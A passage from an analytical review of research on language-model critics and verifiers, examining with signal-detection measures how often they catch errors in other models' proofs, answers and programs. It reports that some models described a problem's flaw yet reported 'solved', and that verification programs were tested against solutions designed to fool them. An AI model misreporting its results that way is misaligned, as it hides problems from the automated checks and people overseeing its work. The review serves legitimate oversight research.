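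Another way to test this is to give the critic wrong answers that vary in plausibility. If the question is the capital of Australia, a critic should reject "Sydney", "Paris" and "photosynthesis", but "Sydney" is by far the most plausible. This method is easy to use, and the same questions can serve at every level of plausibility. But all three answers are equally wrong, so the method varies how noticeable the error is rather than how far the answer is from correct.

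Errors can be ranked by the number of requirements an answer misses. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses ten tasks with five requirements each. The answers to each task are ordered so that each one meets every requirement the previous one meets, plus one more. An answer that meets four requirements is therefore better than one that meets three, however a reader weighs the requirements. The steps between answers may still be uneven, since some omissions are easier to notice than others.

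### What planted errors gain and lose

When researchers plant an error, they know where it is and can confirm that it is an error. They can also run the critic on the clean copy to measure its false-alarm rate on the same material.

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that generators make. In Mahmud's circuit designs, critics missed about three times as many real bugs as planted ones. Hit rates on planted errors may therefore overstate how well critics detect real ones.

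The way researchers select errors can have the opposite effect. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. Each model listed a paper's main claims and altered the text to undermine one of them. For example, one paper reports that reviewers can collude to get assigned each other's papers. In the original formula, a reviewer's bid for a paper doubles the score that decides who reviews it. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1 to the score, too little to produce the paper's results.

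Next, the same model removed the errors it considered too easy and searched for the rest, and the team discarded any it found. After a final check that the altered papers would compile, 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 remained.

This selection has a large effect on the hit rates. During the search, GPT-5 found 53% of the errors it had planted and Gemini found 47%. In the final benchmark, with up to ten guesses per paper, GPT-5 found 31% of its own surviving errors and Gemini 23%. The two tests also differ in other ways, since during the search the models knew that someone had tried to break one of the paper's claims, and they read the source files instead of PDFs. But a benchmark made of errors that a model has already missed will produce low hit rates whatever their size.

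Planted errors also need checking, because some may not be real errors. When people examined 59 errors planted by each model, they judged 97% of GPT-5's and 90% of Gemini's to be valid. If one in ten is invalid, a perfect critic will appear to miss 10% of the planted errors.

### Plausible wrong answers are harder to discriminate

The clearest evidence comes from trivia questions. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, gave 7,227 of them to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. The model answered 75.5% correctly. The researchers then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N".

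Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a d' of 1.67. Kumaran and colleagues treat a correct answer as the signal and report a criterion (c) of −1.34. If the flaw is the signal instead, c is +1.34, which is very lenient. If the equal-variance assumption holds, a critic with the same d' and a c of 0 would catch about 80% of the wrong answers but also flag 20% of the correct ones.

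To vary plausibility, the team took 1,929 of the questions and had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each. The hard one was close in meaning to the right answer, the easy one was on the same topic but clearly wrong, and the unrelated one came from a different subject. Gemma judged these and its own answers with a prompt that called each one "the candidate's answer". The table gives c with the flaw as the signal, and the last column is calculated from z(F) = −c − d'/2.

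| Wrong answer | Hit rate | d' | c | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 98% | 5.08 | +0.14 | 0.4% |
| Easy | 89% | 3.07 | +0.33 | 3.1% |
| Hard | 69% | 2.57 | +0.78 | 1.9% |
| Gemma's own | 41% | 1.78 | +1.14 | 2.1% |

The hit rate was 20 percentage points lower on hard answers than on easy ones, a drop of 0.70 in z(H), the z-transformed hit rate. Weaker discrimination accounts for 0.50 of that drop and a higher threshold for the other 0.20. Even the 0.20 may not be a real change in bias, because it is unclear which correct answers the researchers used to measure false alarms at each level, and a different set would give a slightly different false-alarm rate.

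The false-alarm rates suggest that c fell mainly because d' rose as the mistakes became more obvious. This is simpler than the explanation from Kumaran and colleagues, who interpret the change in c as a bias toward "yes" that fades when the answer is clearly wrong. Gemma's threshold was nearly the same for its own, hard and easy answers, at 1.9 to 2.1 standard deviations above the average correct answer. The threshold differed for the unrelated answers, but both error rates there were so close to zero that a few verdicts could change the d' of 5.08 considerably.

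Gemma's own wrong answers differ from the supplied ones in more than plausibility. They come only from questions Gemma got wrong, whereas the supplied answers cover all 1,929 questions, most of which Gemma knew the answer to. When Gemma replaced a supplied wrong answer, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, compared with only about a third of the time when it replaced one of its own. So the 41% hit rate on its own wrong answers partly reflects questions Gemma could not answer, regardless of how plausible its mistakes were.

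The leniency does not carry over to every task either. On the cases labelled "neutral" in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma flagged 66% of its wrong answers and 45% of its correct ones (d' = 0.53, c = −0.15). It leaned slightly towards flagging and was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The pathway experiment had a similar result, although it measured repair instead of flagging. Dobrowolska and colleagues had GPT-4o correct each pathway using four methods, including their own, in which a controller makes small edits one at a time. All four methods removed fewer of the hard errors than of the easy ones.

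Precision, the share of molecules in the repaired pathway that belonged there, was about the same for easy and hard errors. It is the experiment's closest measure to a false-alarm rate, and it gives no sign that GPT-4o treated correct material differently when the errors were hard. The results do not show exactly how many errors GPT-4o overlooked, because a model can notice an error and still repair it badly.

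### One missing requirement or five

On the ladder, the judge sees two answers and either says which is better or calls a tie. Calling a tie or choosing the worse answer counts as a miss. Each pair appears in both orders. The table shows how often three judges chose the better answer, and how often they named a winner when the two answers met exactly the same requirements.

| Judge | Chose better answer, one requirement apart | Chose better answer, five apart | Named a winner between equal answers |
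|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The last column serves as a false-alarm rate. It covers 60 pairs of answers that differ only in wording, so the right verdict is a tie. Llama never called a tie, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position both times, whichever answer was there. Always choosing the same position would score 0.50, so Llama's 0.61 is not far above guessing. But when the answers differed by five requirements, it chose correctly every time.

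Qwen2.5 14B was always right when one answer was better, so it discriminates well at a gap of one. But it also picked a winner in nearly every equal pair, so its picking a winner is no evidence that the two answers differ. This flaw is tolerable when ranking answers, but not when checking whether an answer has any errors.

A gap of five requirements also gives a judge five chances to notice something. If a critic notices each missing requirement 30% of the time, independently of the others, it will notice at least one of five 83% of the time. A critic could therefore do much worse on nearly correct outputs even if each error were equally easy to notice. The pathway results fit this explanation. When Dobrowolska and colleagues raised the share of corrupted steps from 10% to 40%, the share of errors that the methods removed declined only mildly, so each error was about as easy to fix in a pathway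 with many errors as in one with few.

Usami and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5 32B a stricter prompt. The rate at which it named a winner between equal answers fell from 0.26 to 0, but its score on answers that differed by one requirement also fell, from 0.94 to 0.50. It lost those points by declaring ties rather than choosing the worse answer, which is what a higher threshold for naming a winner would produce.

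A rough calculation is consistent with that. If naming a winner between equal answers counts as a false alarm, the ordinary prompt has a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, so d' is z(0.94) − z(0.26), or about 2.2. The strict prompt has a hit rate of 50%, so its d' would be lower than 2.2 only if its true false-alarm rate were above 1.4%. Sixty equal pairs are too few to distinguish 1.4% from zero.

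The researchers warn against concluding that discrimination stayed the same. They did not randomize the strict prompt, they have few results from it, and two prompts give only two points. To support that conclusion, they argue, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference in slope counts as none and then show that the real difference is smaller, not merely fail to find a difference.

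These judges are small and now old, and the ladder covers only ten synthetic tasks. In a later experiment, the same team tested newer judges on 96 short programs, each paired with an equivalent program written differently and with a faulty one. With both the ordinary and the strict prompt, Qwen3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super called a tie on every equivalent pair. With the ordinary prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose the correct program over the faulty one every time, and Qwen3.8 did so 96% of the time. The strict prompt lowered none of the three judges' scores by more than about one percentage point, so strict prompts do not generally cause a drop like the earlier one from 0.94 to 0.50.

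The programs were simple, and the results pool all the faults. But the same programs would suit a proper psychometric function. The researchers ran each one on every permitted input, so they could have sorted the faults by the share of inputs each program gets wrong, just as you could sort leap-year rules by the number of years they misclassify.

### Large errors that critics overlook

In scientific papers, an error's size is only loosely related to how visible it is. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts. Each error contradicted something still in the manuscript, so a careful reader could find it. Two open-weight models that can read figures, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the manuscripts. An error counted as detected only if the review identified both its location and its nature.

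The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. The table shows how often each model caught each of three types of error when it received only the text.

| Planted error | Example | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | A "significant" improvement with p = 0.08 | 67% | 28% |
| Contradictory number | A 2.5× speed-up in the abstract, 2.25× in the results | 36% | 1% |
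| Reversed trend | Accuracy gets worse with depth, but the tables show it improving | 0% | 0% |

Neither model caught any reversed trends, although reversing a trend is surely a larger error than writing 2.5 for 2.25. A likely reason is that a reader has to compare the text with a table to catch a reversed trend, but can see from the sentence alone that p = 0.08 does not support the word "significant". That cannot be the whole explanation, because catching contradictory numbers also requires comparing two places, and Pixtral-Large caught a third of them. Some of these rates must also rest on few examples, since the 145 errors are spread over eight types.

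Telling the models to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Alharbi's results don't show whether the models got better at telling errors from correct text or just flagged more. The models also reviewed clean manuscripts, but Alharbi used those reviews to compare the models' scores with human ones and gives no false-alarm rate. The scores suggest that the models were lenient, since they averaged at least 7 out of 10 for every group of manuscripts, including the clear rejections, which human reviewers had given 3.4.

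The planted errors in *FLAWS* were all meant to undermine a main claim of the paper, so their consequences were roughly similar, but some types were harder to detect than others. During the search that removed easy errors, GPT-5 found 63% of its wrong assumptions, 53% of its errors in algorithms and proofs, and only 34% of its faulty or incomplete analyses. Gemini found 44%, 61% and 33%, respectively. Faulty analysis was the hardest type for both models, but the easiest type differed.

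The final benchmark also has a problem with bias. GPT-5 did best of the five models Xi and colleagues tested, finding 39.1% of all errors within ten guesses, compared with 19.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5 typically listed nine suspicious passages per paper, and Gemini only four. When only each model's top guess counted, GPT-5 found 9.0% and Gemini 6.6%. Xi and colleagues didn't test the models on the clean papers, so some of GPT-5's lead may come from flagging more passages.

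In the pathways, by contrast, errors that altered more text were generally easier to spot. An inserted step was the easiest to remove, a reversed relationship was harder, and a single wrong molecule was the hardest. A sentence with one wrong molecule still reads smoothly, and spotting the error takes specific knowledge of what that molecule does.

### What recent models catch, and what they report

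The engineering study uses newer models and pairs every flawed problem with a correct version. Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems without warning them that some were impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. In the flawed version, a gauge shows the left end of the beam moving down, although the rest of the data imply that it lifts. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve".

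GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven, Claude Sonnet 5 three and Claude Haiku 4.5 two. Engineering skill explains only part of this difference. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, four times as many as Opus 4.8.

False alarms were rare except from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It rejected 14 of the valid problems and ten impossible ones, for a d' of about −0.35, and every time it cited only the difficulty of calculating by hand. Sonnet 5 rejected three impossible problems, so without the valid twins, gpt-oss-120b would have looked like the better critic.

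Some misses occurred even though the model had noticed the flaw. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model described the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and then reported "solved". An engineer reading the reply would learn about the flaw, but it would be hidden from software that reads only the status.

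The answer format strongly affects how many flaws a model reports. Yang and Wang later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from nine, while its false alarms rose from zero to two. With the log-linear correction, its d' rose from about 1.6 to 3.5. Since the model was the same, the first d' must have understated what it could detect when given a reason to look. However, the new format also reduced the number of valid problems Opus 4.8 solved from 24 to 19.

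Results can also change from one day to the next. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in its first three runs, then only 12 in a run about a day later with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its answers vary that much. Anyone who tested large errors one day and small errors the next could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of error size.

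### Is the fall gradual or sharp?

On average, the decline in detection looks gradual. Gemma's hit rate fell from 98% to 89% to 69% as the supplied answers became more plausible, and its average stated confidence in those answers rose from 0.06 to 0.12 to 0.31. But there are only three levels, and "unrelated", "easy" and "hard" are ordered categories with no defined distances between them, so a slope would have no clear meaning.

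The pathway experiment has only two levels of difficulty. The ladder experiment has five gap sizes, measured in a proper unit, but two of its three judges had perfect or nearly perfect scores at the smallest gap, so their scores show almost no decline. None of the three experiments has a fitted slope.

The change was much sharper for the overloaded beams. Claude Fable 5.1 went from rejecting none to rejecting all of them within a fraction of a percent.

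A critic's hit rate can fall sharply on each task as errors get smaller, yet seem to fall gradually when averaged over many tasks. Suppose a critic checks ten calculations by redoing them. In one it notices any error above 1%, in another any error above 2%, and so on up to 10%. Its hit rate on each calculation jumps from zero to 100% at that boundary, but the average over all ten rises by only ten percentage points for each extra 1% of error. Fable 5.1's results fit this pattern, since its boundary on those beams did not hold on a wider set of problems.

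Zhang and Martinez measured a strong correlation between repeated verdicts, which is another reason to suspect sharp boundaries in different places. If that is how Gemma works, its hit rate of 69% means it almost always rejects about seven in ten of the hard answers and almost always accepts the others. Kumaran and colleagues collected only one verdict per answer, at temperature zero, so their data cannot show whether it does. A better test would be to plant errors of many sizes in copies of the same piece of work, such as a calculation that is wrong by anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, and mix them with error-free copies.

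## Do critics miss more errors when a stronger model makes them?

In the largest test of this, critics caught a much smaller share of wrong answers from strong generators than from weak ones, even on the same problems. This is probably partly because critics were more lenient toward the strong generators' work, not just because they had more difficulty telling right from wrong. Critics can still catch strong generators' errors, though. GPT-5 flagged 94% of the flawed solutions in a 2025 test that used olympiad proofs by some of the best models of the time.

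A stronger generator's errors may be smaller than a weaker one's or of a different kind, and they appear in better-written work. The stronger generator also fails mostly on hard problems, which are hard for the critic too.

### Fifteen models checking one another

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and critics, giving 225 pairings. Fourteen were open-weight models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and one was GPT-4o. Each model answered each of 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks 64 times. Just over half the questions were in mathematics, and the rest tested general knowledge or reasoning about short texts. The critics saw a question and one response, without the answer key, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A response counted as flawed only if its final answer was wrong, so a right answer reached by bad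 reasoning counted as correct.

The researchers measured hit rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so that differences in difficulty wouldn't distort the comparison. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. To measure how often critics accepted correct answers, they used only problems that every generator had got right at least once.

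In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly every critic caught a smaller share of errors from stronger generators, and this pattern held in all three subject areas. In most pairings, critics accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and this share rose slightly as the generators got stronger.

In one of the paper's examples, two generators fail on the same problem. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 26/36. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the ten odd-sum cases and concluded that the sum is always even. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o omitted the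 case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B called that solution "logically sound and mathematically accurate", although it had just solved the problem correctly.

GPT-4o's solution is more coherent than Llama's, but its error is also smaller, at 1/36 compared with 10/36. We can't tell from this pair which difference fooled the critic. We can't tell from the averages either, because giving models the same problems doesn't make their errors the same size.

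Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in hit rates to a decline in surface-level errors. They had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong responses for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. It found such errors in fewer of the wrong responses from stronger generators. But GPT-4.1-mini is acting as a critic here, so if critics miss more errors from stronger generators, it will have missed more of their surface-level errors too, and the true decline will be smaller than the measured one.

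Hit rates still fell with stronger generators when the critics were two Qwen3 models that reason at length, when the team added the much larger Qwen3-235B, and when they tried two other prompts. With one of those prompts, the critic had to solve the problem first and then compare answers.

The critic and generator in the pairing with the 17% hit rate come from the same developer, and models from one developer may share blind spots. That could have lowered that hit rate, but it can't explain a trend that nearly every critic shows.

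The answer keys might also be wrong. When a strong model "fails" on a problem it nearly always solves, the key is sometimes the most likely source of the error, and a critic that accepts the answer is then correct. The team used several programs and models to match answers to the key, which helps with differences in format but not with errors in the key. Still, wrong keys could not explain most of the fall in the critic's hit rate. Even if half of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors were correct, and the critic accepted nearly all of those, it would catch only about a third of the real errors, compared with 68% of Llama's.

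### What a fall from 68% to 17% means

Calculating d' from these hit rates also requires the false-alarm rates for the same two pairings. Zhou and colleagues show those as colored cells in a chart and describe them only in general terms, so the false-alarm rates in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed F, Llama 3.1 8B | Assumed F, Qwen3-32B | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.75 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 1.12 |
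| 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.75 → 1.10 | 0.41 → 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.14 → 1.10 | 0.10 → 1.50 |

If the critic flagged 10% of correct answers from both generators, it could barely tell Qwen3-32B's wrong answers from its right ones. If its false-alarm rate dropped to 2% for Qwen3-32B, it kept well over half of its discrimination. In the last row, discrimination hardly changes, and nearly all of the drop in the hit rate comes from bias.

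The middle row seems the most realistic to me. Zhou and colleagues describe a slight increase in acceptance of correct answers, but the first row has no increase and the last has a larger one, from 75% to 98%. For d' to stay at 1.75, the critic would have had to flag only about three in a thousand of Qwen3-32B's correct answers.

The hit rates and false-alarm rates also come from different sets of problems. The hit-rate set excludes problems that the strongest generators always solve, and the false-alarm set excludes problems that the weakest never solve, so the false-alarm set is easier. Critics raise more false alarms on hard problems, so even the real values from the chart would probably understate the false-alarm rates that correspond to the 68% and 17% hit rates.

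A rise in c also doesn't necessarily mean that the critic has become more lenient in the ordinary sense. Suppose everything a strong generator writes, right or wrong, looks less suspicious by the same amount, perhaps because it is better organized. Both humps then shift down relative to the critic's threshold, and H and F fall while d' stays the same. The same changes would occur if the humps had stayed put and the critic had raised its threshold, so we can't tell from H and F which happened.

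In the middle row, for example, the average correct answer moves 0.77 standard deviations further below the threshold, and the average wrong answer moves 1.42. We could say that all of Qwen3-32B's work looks 0.77 standard deviations more convincing than Llama's, and that its wrong answers look another 0.65 more convincing, which is the only part of the shift that is a loss of discrimination.

The critic used the same prompt throughout, and nobody told it which model had written each answer, so I think its threshold probably stayed the same while the work it was judging changed. Either way, a threshold that suits a weak generator's work will be too lenient for a strong one's, so anyone running a critic needs to set it again when they upgrade the generator.

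### Hard problems mostly lead to false alarms

Problem difficulty had a different effect from generator strength. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it and split the problems into four equal groups. As problems got easier, critics accepted correct answers more often, but how often they caught wrong answers showed no consistent trend. The exceptions were the two Qwen3 reasoning models, which also caught more errors on easier problems.

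The reason seems to be that critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, their own answer is often wrong, so they reject a correct one. In 39% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake.

On hard questions with only three possible answers, this habit can make a critic worse than chance. Suppose the critic always gets such a question wrong. It then rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own. When the generator is also wrong, it gives one of the two wrong answers, and half the time that matches the critic's answer, so the critic accepts it. The critic's hit rate is then 50% and its false-alarm rate is 100%, so d' is strongly negative. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on the hard questions about short texts and explain it this way.

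The hit rates also affect how useful checking is. The researchers had GPT-4o check each generator's answers to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems and kept only those it accepted. Accuracy rose most for weak to medium generators, which made many errors that GPT-4o could catch. Filtering narrowed Gemma 2 9B's accuracy gap with Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. The strongest generators gained little, partly because they made fewer errors and partly because GPT-4o missed a larger share of them.

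### Olympiad proofs, graded step by step

Checking the final answer is a crude way to test whether work is correct, and proofs often have no final answer to check. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps to 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads. Discarding badly formatted attempts left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps.

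Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, then graded every step. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked a step as wrong if it was false, if it relied on a result without justifying it, or if it built on an earlier wrong step. They marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as flawed, and none of the flaws had been inserted deliberately.

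The team tested 29 critics on three tasks: marking each step as right or wrong, judging the whole solution, and naming the first wrong step. The last task is the same as in ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that uses solutions from weaker generators. Both benchmarks score this task by the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions where the critic correctly names the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions where it reports no error.

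Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to grade the steps of a solution, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 and 2.5. Stronger generators are only one possible cause of these drops. Hard2Verify also has harder problems, 78.5% of them are open-ended compared with about 10% in ProcessBench, and a step in Hard2Verify can fail for being poorly justified.

The drop also measures something narrower than whether the critic notices a problem. On Hard2Verify, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 78% of the flawed solutions but named the right step in only 28%. It flagged 44% of the correct solutions as well, which gives a d' of about 0.9. That critic was far from waving everything through. It was suspicious of a great deal and usually suspicious of the wrong step. (The false-alarm rate appears to rest on only 18 correct solutions, so it is a rough figure.)

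Most weak critics did tend to accept the steps they checked, right or wrong. Pandit and colleagues report both error rates for every critic on single steps, so for this test we can calculate d' and c without assuming anything about F.

| Critic | Flawed steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 2.38 | +0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 1.97 | +0.20 |
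| gpt-oss-120b | 61.7% | 5.5% | 1.90 | +0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 1.80 | +1.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.03 | +1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.3% | 3.2% | 0.82 | +1.44 |

GPT-4.1 was more lenient than GPT-5 and worse at telling flawed steps from correct ones, and the second difference matters more. If GPT-4.1 had flagged as many correct steps as GPT-5 did, the equal-variance formula predicts that it would have caught about 29% of the flawed steps, which is twice as many as it actually caught but far below GPT-5's 79%.

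Bias explains much more of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Their hit rates differ by 18 percentage points, but their d' values are nearly equal. At gpt-oss-120b's false-alarm rate, Claude Sonnet 4 would have caught about 58% of the flawed steps, compared with 62% for gpt-oss-120b. Hit rate alone would make one critic look much better at mathematics than the other.

The table also helps estimate the false-alarm rates missing from Zhou and colleagues' study, since both studies used Qwen2.5-72B. In the table, the model flagged 3.2% of correct steps and 9.5% of correct whole solutions, with a d' of about 0.8 at both levels. The material differs between the studies, but given these results, it seems reasonable to assume a false-alarm rate of 2% to 10% for a strong generator's work.

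All of these numbers are less precise than they would be with 1,860 independent steps, because the steps come from only 200 solutions. Once a solution goes wrong, every step that depends on the error also counts as wrong, so a critic that spots the first error can get credit for detecting several.

### Whose errors were hardest to catch?

Pandit and colleagues also split their results by generator, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as critics. All three caught the most errors in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, which produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, but the grading method may partly explain the agreement. If Claude Sonnet 4's solutions contain longer runs of wrong steps that follow from one early error, a critic gets more hits for noticing that error.

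The pattern holds less well among the strongest generators. GPT-5 produced clearly more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch. Even GPT-5 caught a smaller share of Gemini's errors than of its own. So a generator's success rate doesn't fully predict how hard its errors are to catch.

False alarms also departed from the expected pattern, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as critic flagging about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's. If everything a stronger generator writes looked more convincing, the rate for GPT-5 should have been lower. Gemini may find its own way of writing a proof easier to follow.

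### GPT-5 caught most flawed proofs

The best result in Hard2Verify suggests that critics can detect strong generators' errors. When GPT-5 judged whole solutions, it flagged 94% of the flawed ones and 14% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 90% and a d' of about 2.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 86%. GPT-4.1, judging the same solutions, caught only 20% of the flawed ones.

The whole-solution task is lenient because a solution counts as flagged if the critic marks any step as wrong, and flawed solutions contain about five wrong steps on average. The critic therefore gets several chances at each solution, and can even score a hit by objecting to a correct step. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly for the first wrong step, it named the right one in 63% of flawed solutions. Having it mark every step, then taking the first one it marked as wrong, raised balanced accuracy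 on this task from 71% to 77%.

This scoring rule also reverses the direction of the bias. GPT-5 is lenient on single steps (c = +0.39) but strict on whole solutions (c ≈ −0.2), because occasional false alarms on single steps add up over a long solution. A critic's criterion therefore depends on whether it is judging a step or a whole solution, as well as on the critic itself.

A second encouraging result in the same paper comes from having each of the three generators check its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, so a critic may not need to be as powerful as the generator it checks.

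I think this comparison shows less than it seems to. A critic that accepts every step is right only about the correct steps, so its score equals the generator's. To beat that score, a critic only has to flag more flawed steps than correct ones, which is easy when many steps are flawed.

Qwen2.5-72B missed 85% of the flawed steps. Of the 1,860 pooled steps, it flagged about 119 flawed ones and 35 correct ones, so it judged about 63% of the steps correctly. The generators had written 58% of them correctly. By this test, verifying was easier even for Qwen2.5-72B than solving was for the frontier models, but it misses too many errors to be relied on to check an olympiad proof.

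### Is it the generator's strength or the gap?

Critics may miss more errors from strong generators only when the generator is stronger than the critic. If so, hit rates would stay steady as long as critics improved at the same pace as generators. If the generator's strength matters regardless of the critic's, hit rates would fall even when both improve together.

Much of the evidence is compatible with the gap explanation. The fall from 68% to 17% came when the generator changed from Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker problem solver than the critic, Qwen2.5-72B, to Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. The worst critics in Hard2Verify were mostly weak at mathematics themselves. Across all of Zhou and colleagues' problems, the models that solved more problems were also better at checking them. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that, as their models got larger, they got better at critiquing summaries faster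 than their summaries got harder to critique.

But the gap can't explain everything. GPT-5 solved the olympiad problems better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it was worse at catching Gemini's errors than its own. Qwen2.5-72B solved the problem about primes and then approved a wrong solution to it. Zhou and colleagues saw this more generally on the easiest mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their accuracy in checking other models' answers differed by about ten percentage points.

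Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as critics and found that GPT-4o's advantage in catching errors shrank as the generators improved. On reasoning about short texts, both critics caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o. Neither critic was stronger than that generator, so the comparison doesn't show how a critic much stronger than the generator would do.

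A direct test would be to predict z(H) from the problem-solving abilities of the critic and the generator. If only the gap between them matters, a given improvement in the critic should raise z(H) by as much as the same improvement in the generator lowers it. If the generator's effect is larger, errors will get harder to catch even when critics improve as much as generators do. A grid like Zhou and colleagues' would suit this test, though it would need the corresponding false-alarm rates to separate discrimination from bias.

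I think the gap in ability between critic and generator explains missed errors better than the generator's strength does, mainly because general-purpose models checking the same olympiad proofs caught anywhere from 16% to 94% of the flawed solutions. The generator's strength alone would not explain that range. But a stronger critic can still miss errors, because it may fail to use its ability to solve a problem when it reads a persuasive wrong solution.

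A critic's detection rate on one generator's errors may also be a poor guide to its rate on another's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues this with a mathematical model in which each error has its own probability of being missed by the critic. It cites Zhou and colleagues as evidence that stronger generators make more of the errors that critics nearly always miss. It recommends testing a critic on mistakes from the generator it will check, rather than on planted errors or another model's mistakes.

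### What newer models show

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are now old, and even GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. More recent tests show that critics still make many mistakes, but these tests do not isolate the effect of the generator's strength.

*AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) has models judge proofs written by other models and counts a hit only if the critic's reasons and its location of the error agree with those of experts. The best critic, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, managed this for 55.8% of the invalid proofs. That figure is low partly because of the strict scoring, which lowered the average hit rate across all critics by 12.3 percentage points.

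Newer models can also lean toward rejecting work. In *VerifierBench* (October 2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall. On tasks that require an agent to leave a system in a particular state, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the solutions designed to fool them and only 23% of the valid ones.

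Writing a checker in advance differs from reading a finished solution. A checker that accepts only one particular result will probably reject a valid solution that takes another route. The average acceptance rate was 79% for correct calls to software tools, compared with 40% for correct code.

Critics that read the work also differ in the direction of their bias. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the critics that supply rewards in training, concludes that they lean toward accepting, and cites one that passed 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark while rejecting 16.2% of correct ones. But it also describes AceMath-7B-RM, which passed only 2% of artificially corrupted answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. Leniency toward strong generators should therefore be measured for each critic rather than assumed.

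### Choosing between research proposals

Some work, such as a research proposal, has no answer key and no proof to check step by step. Nobody can say for certain whether a proposal is good until someone has done the research, and perhaps not even then.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

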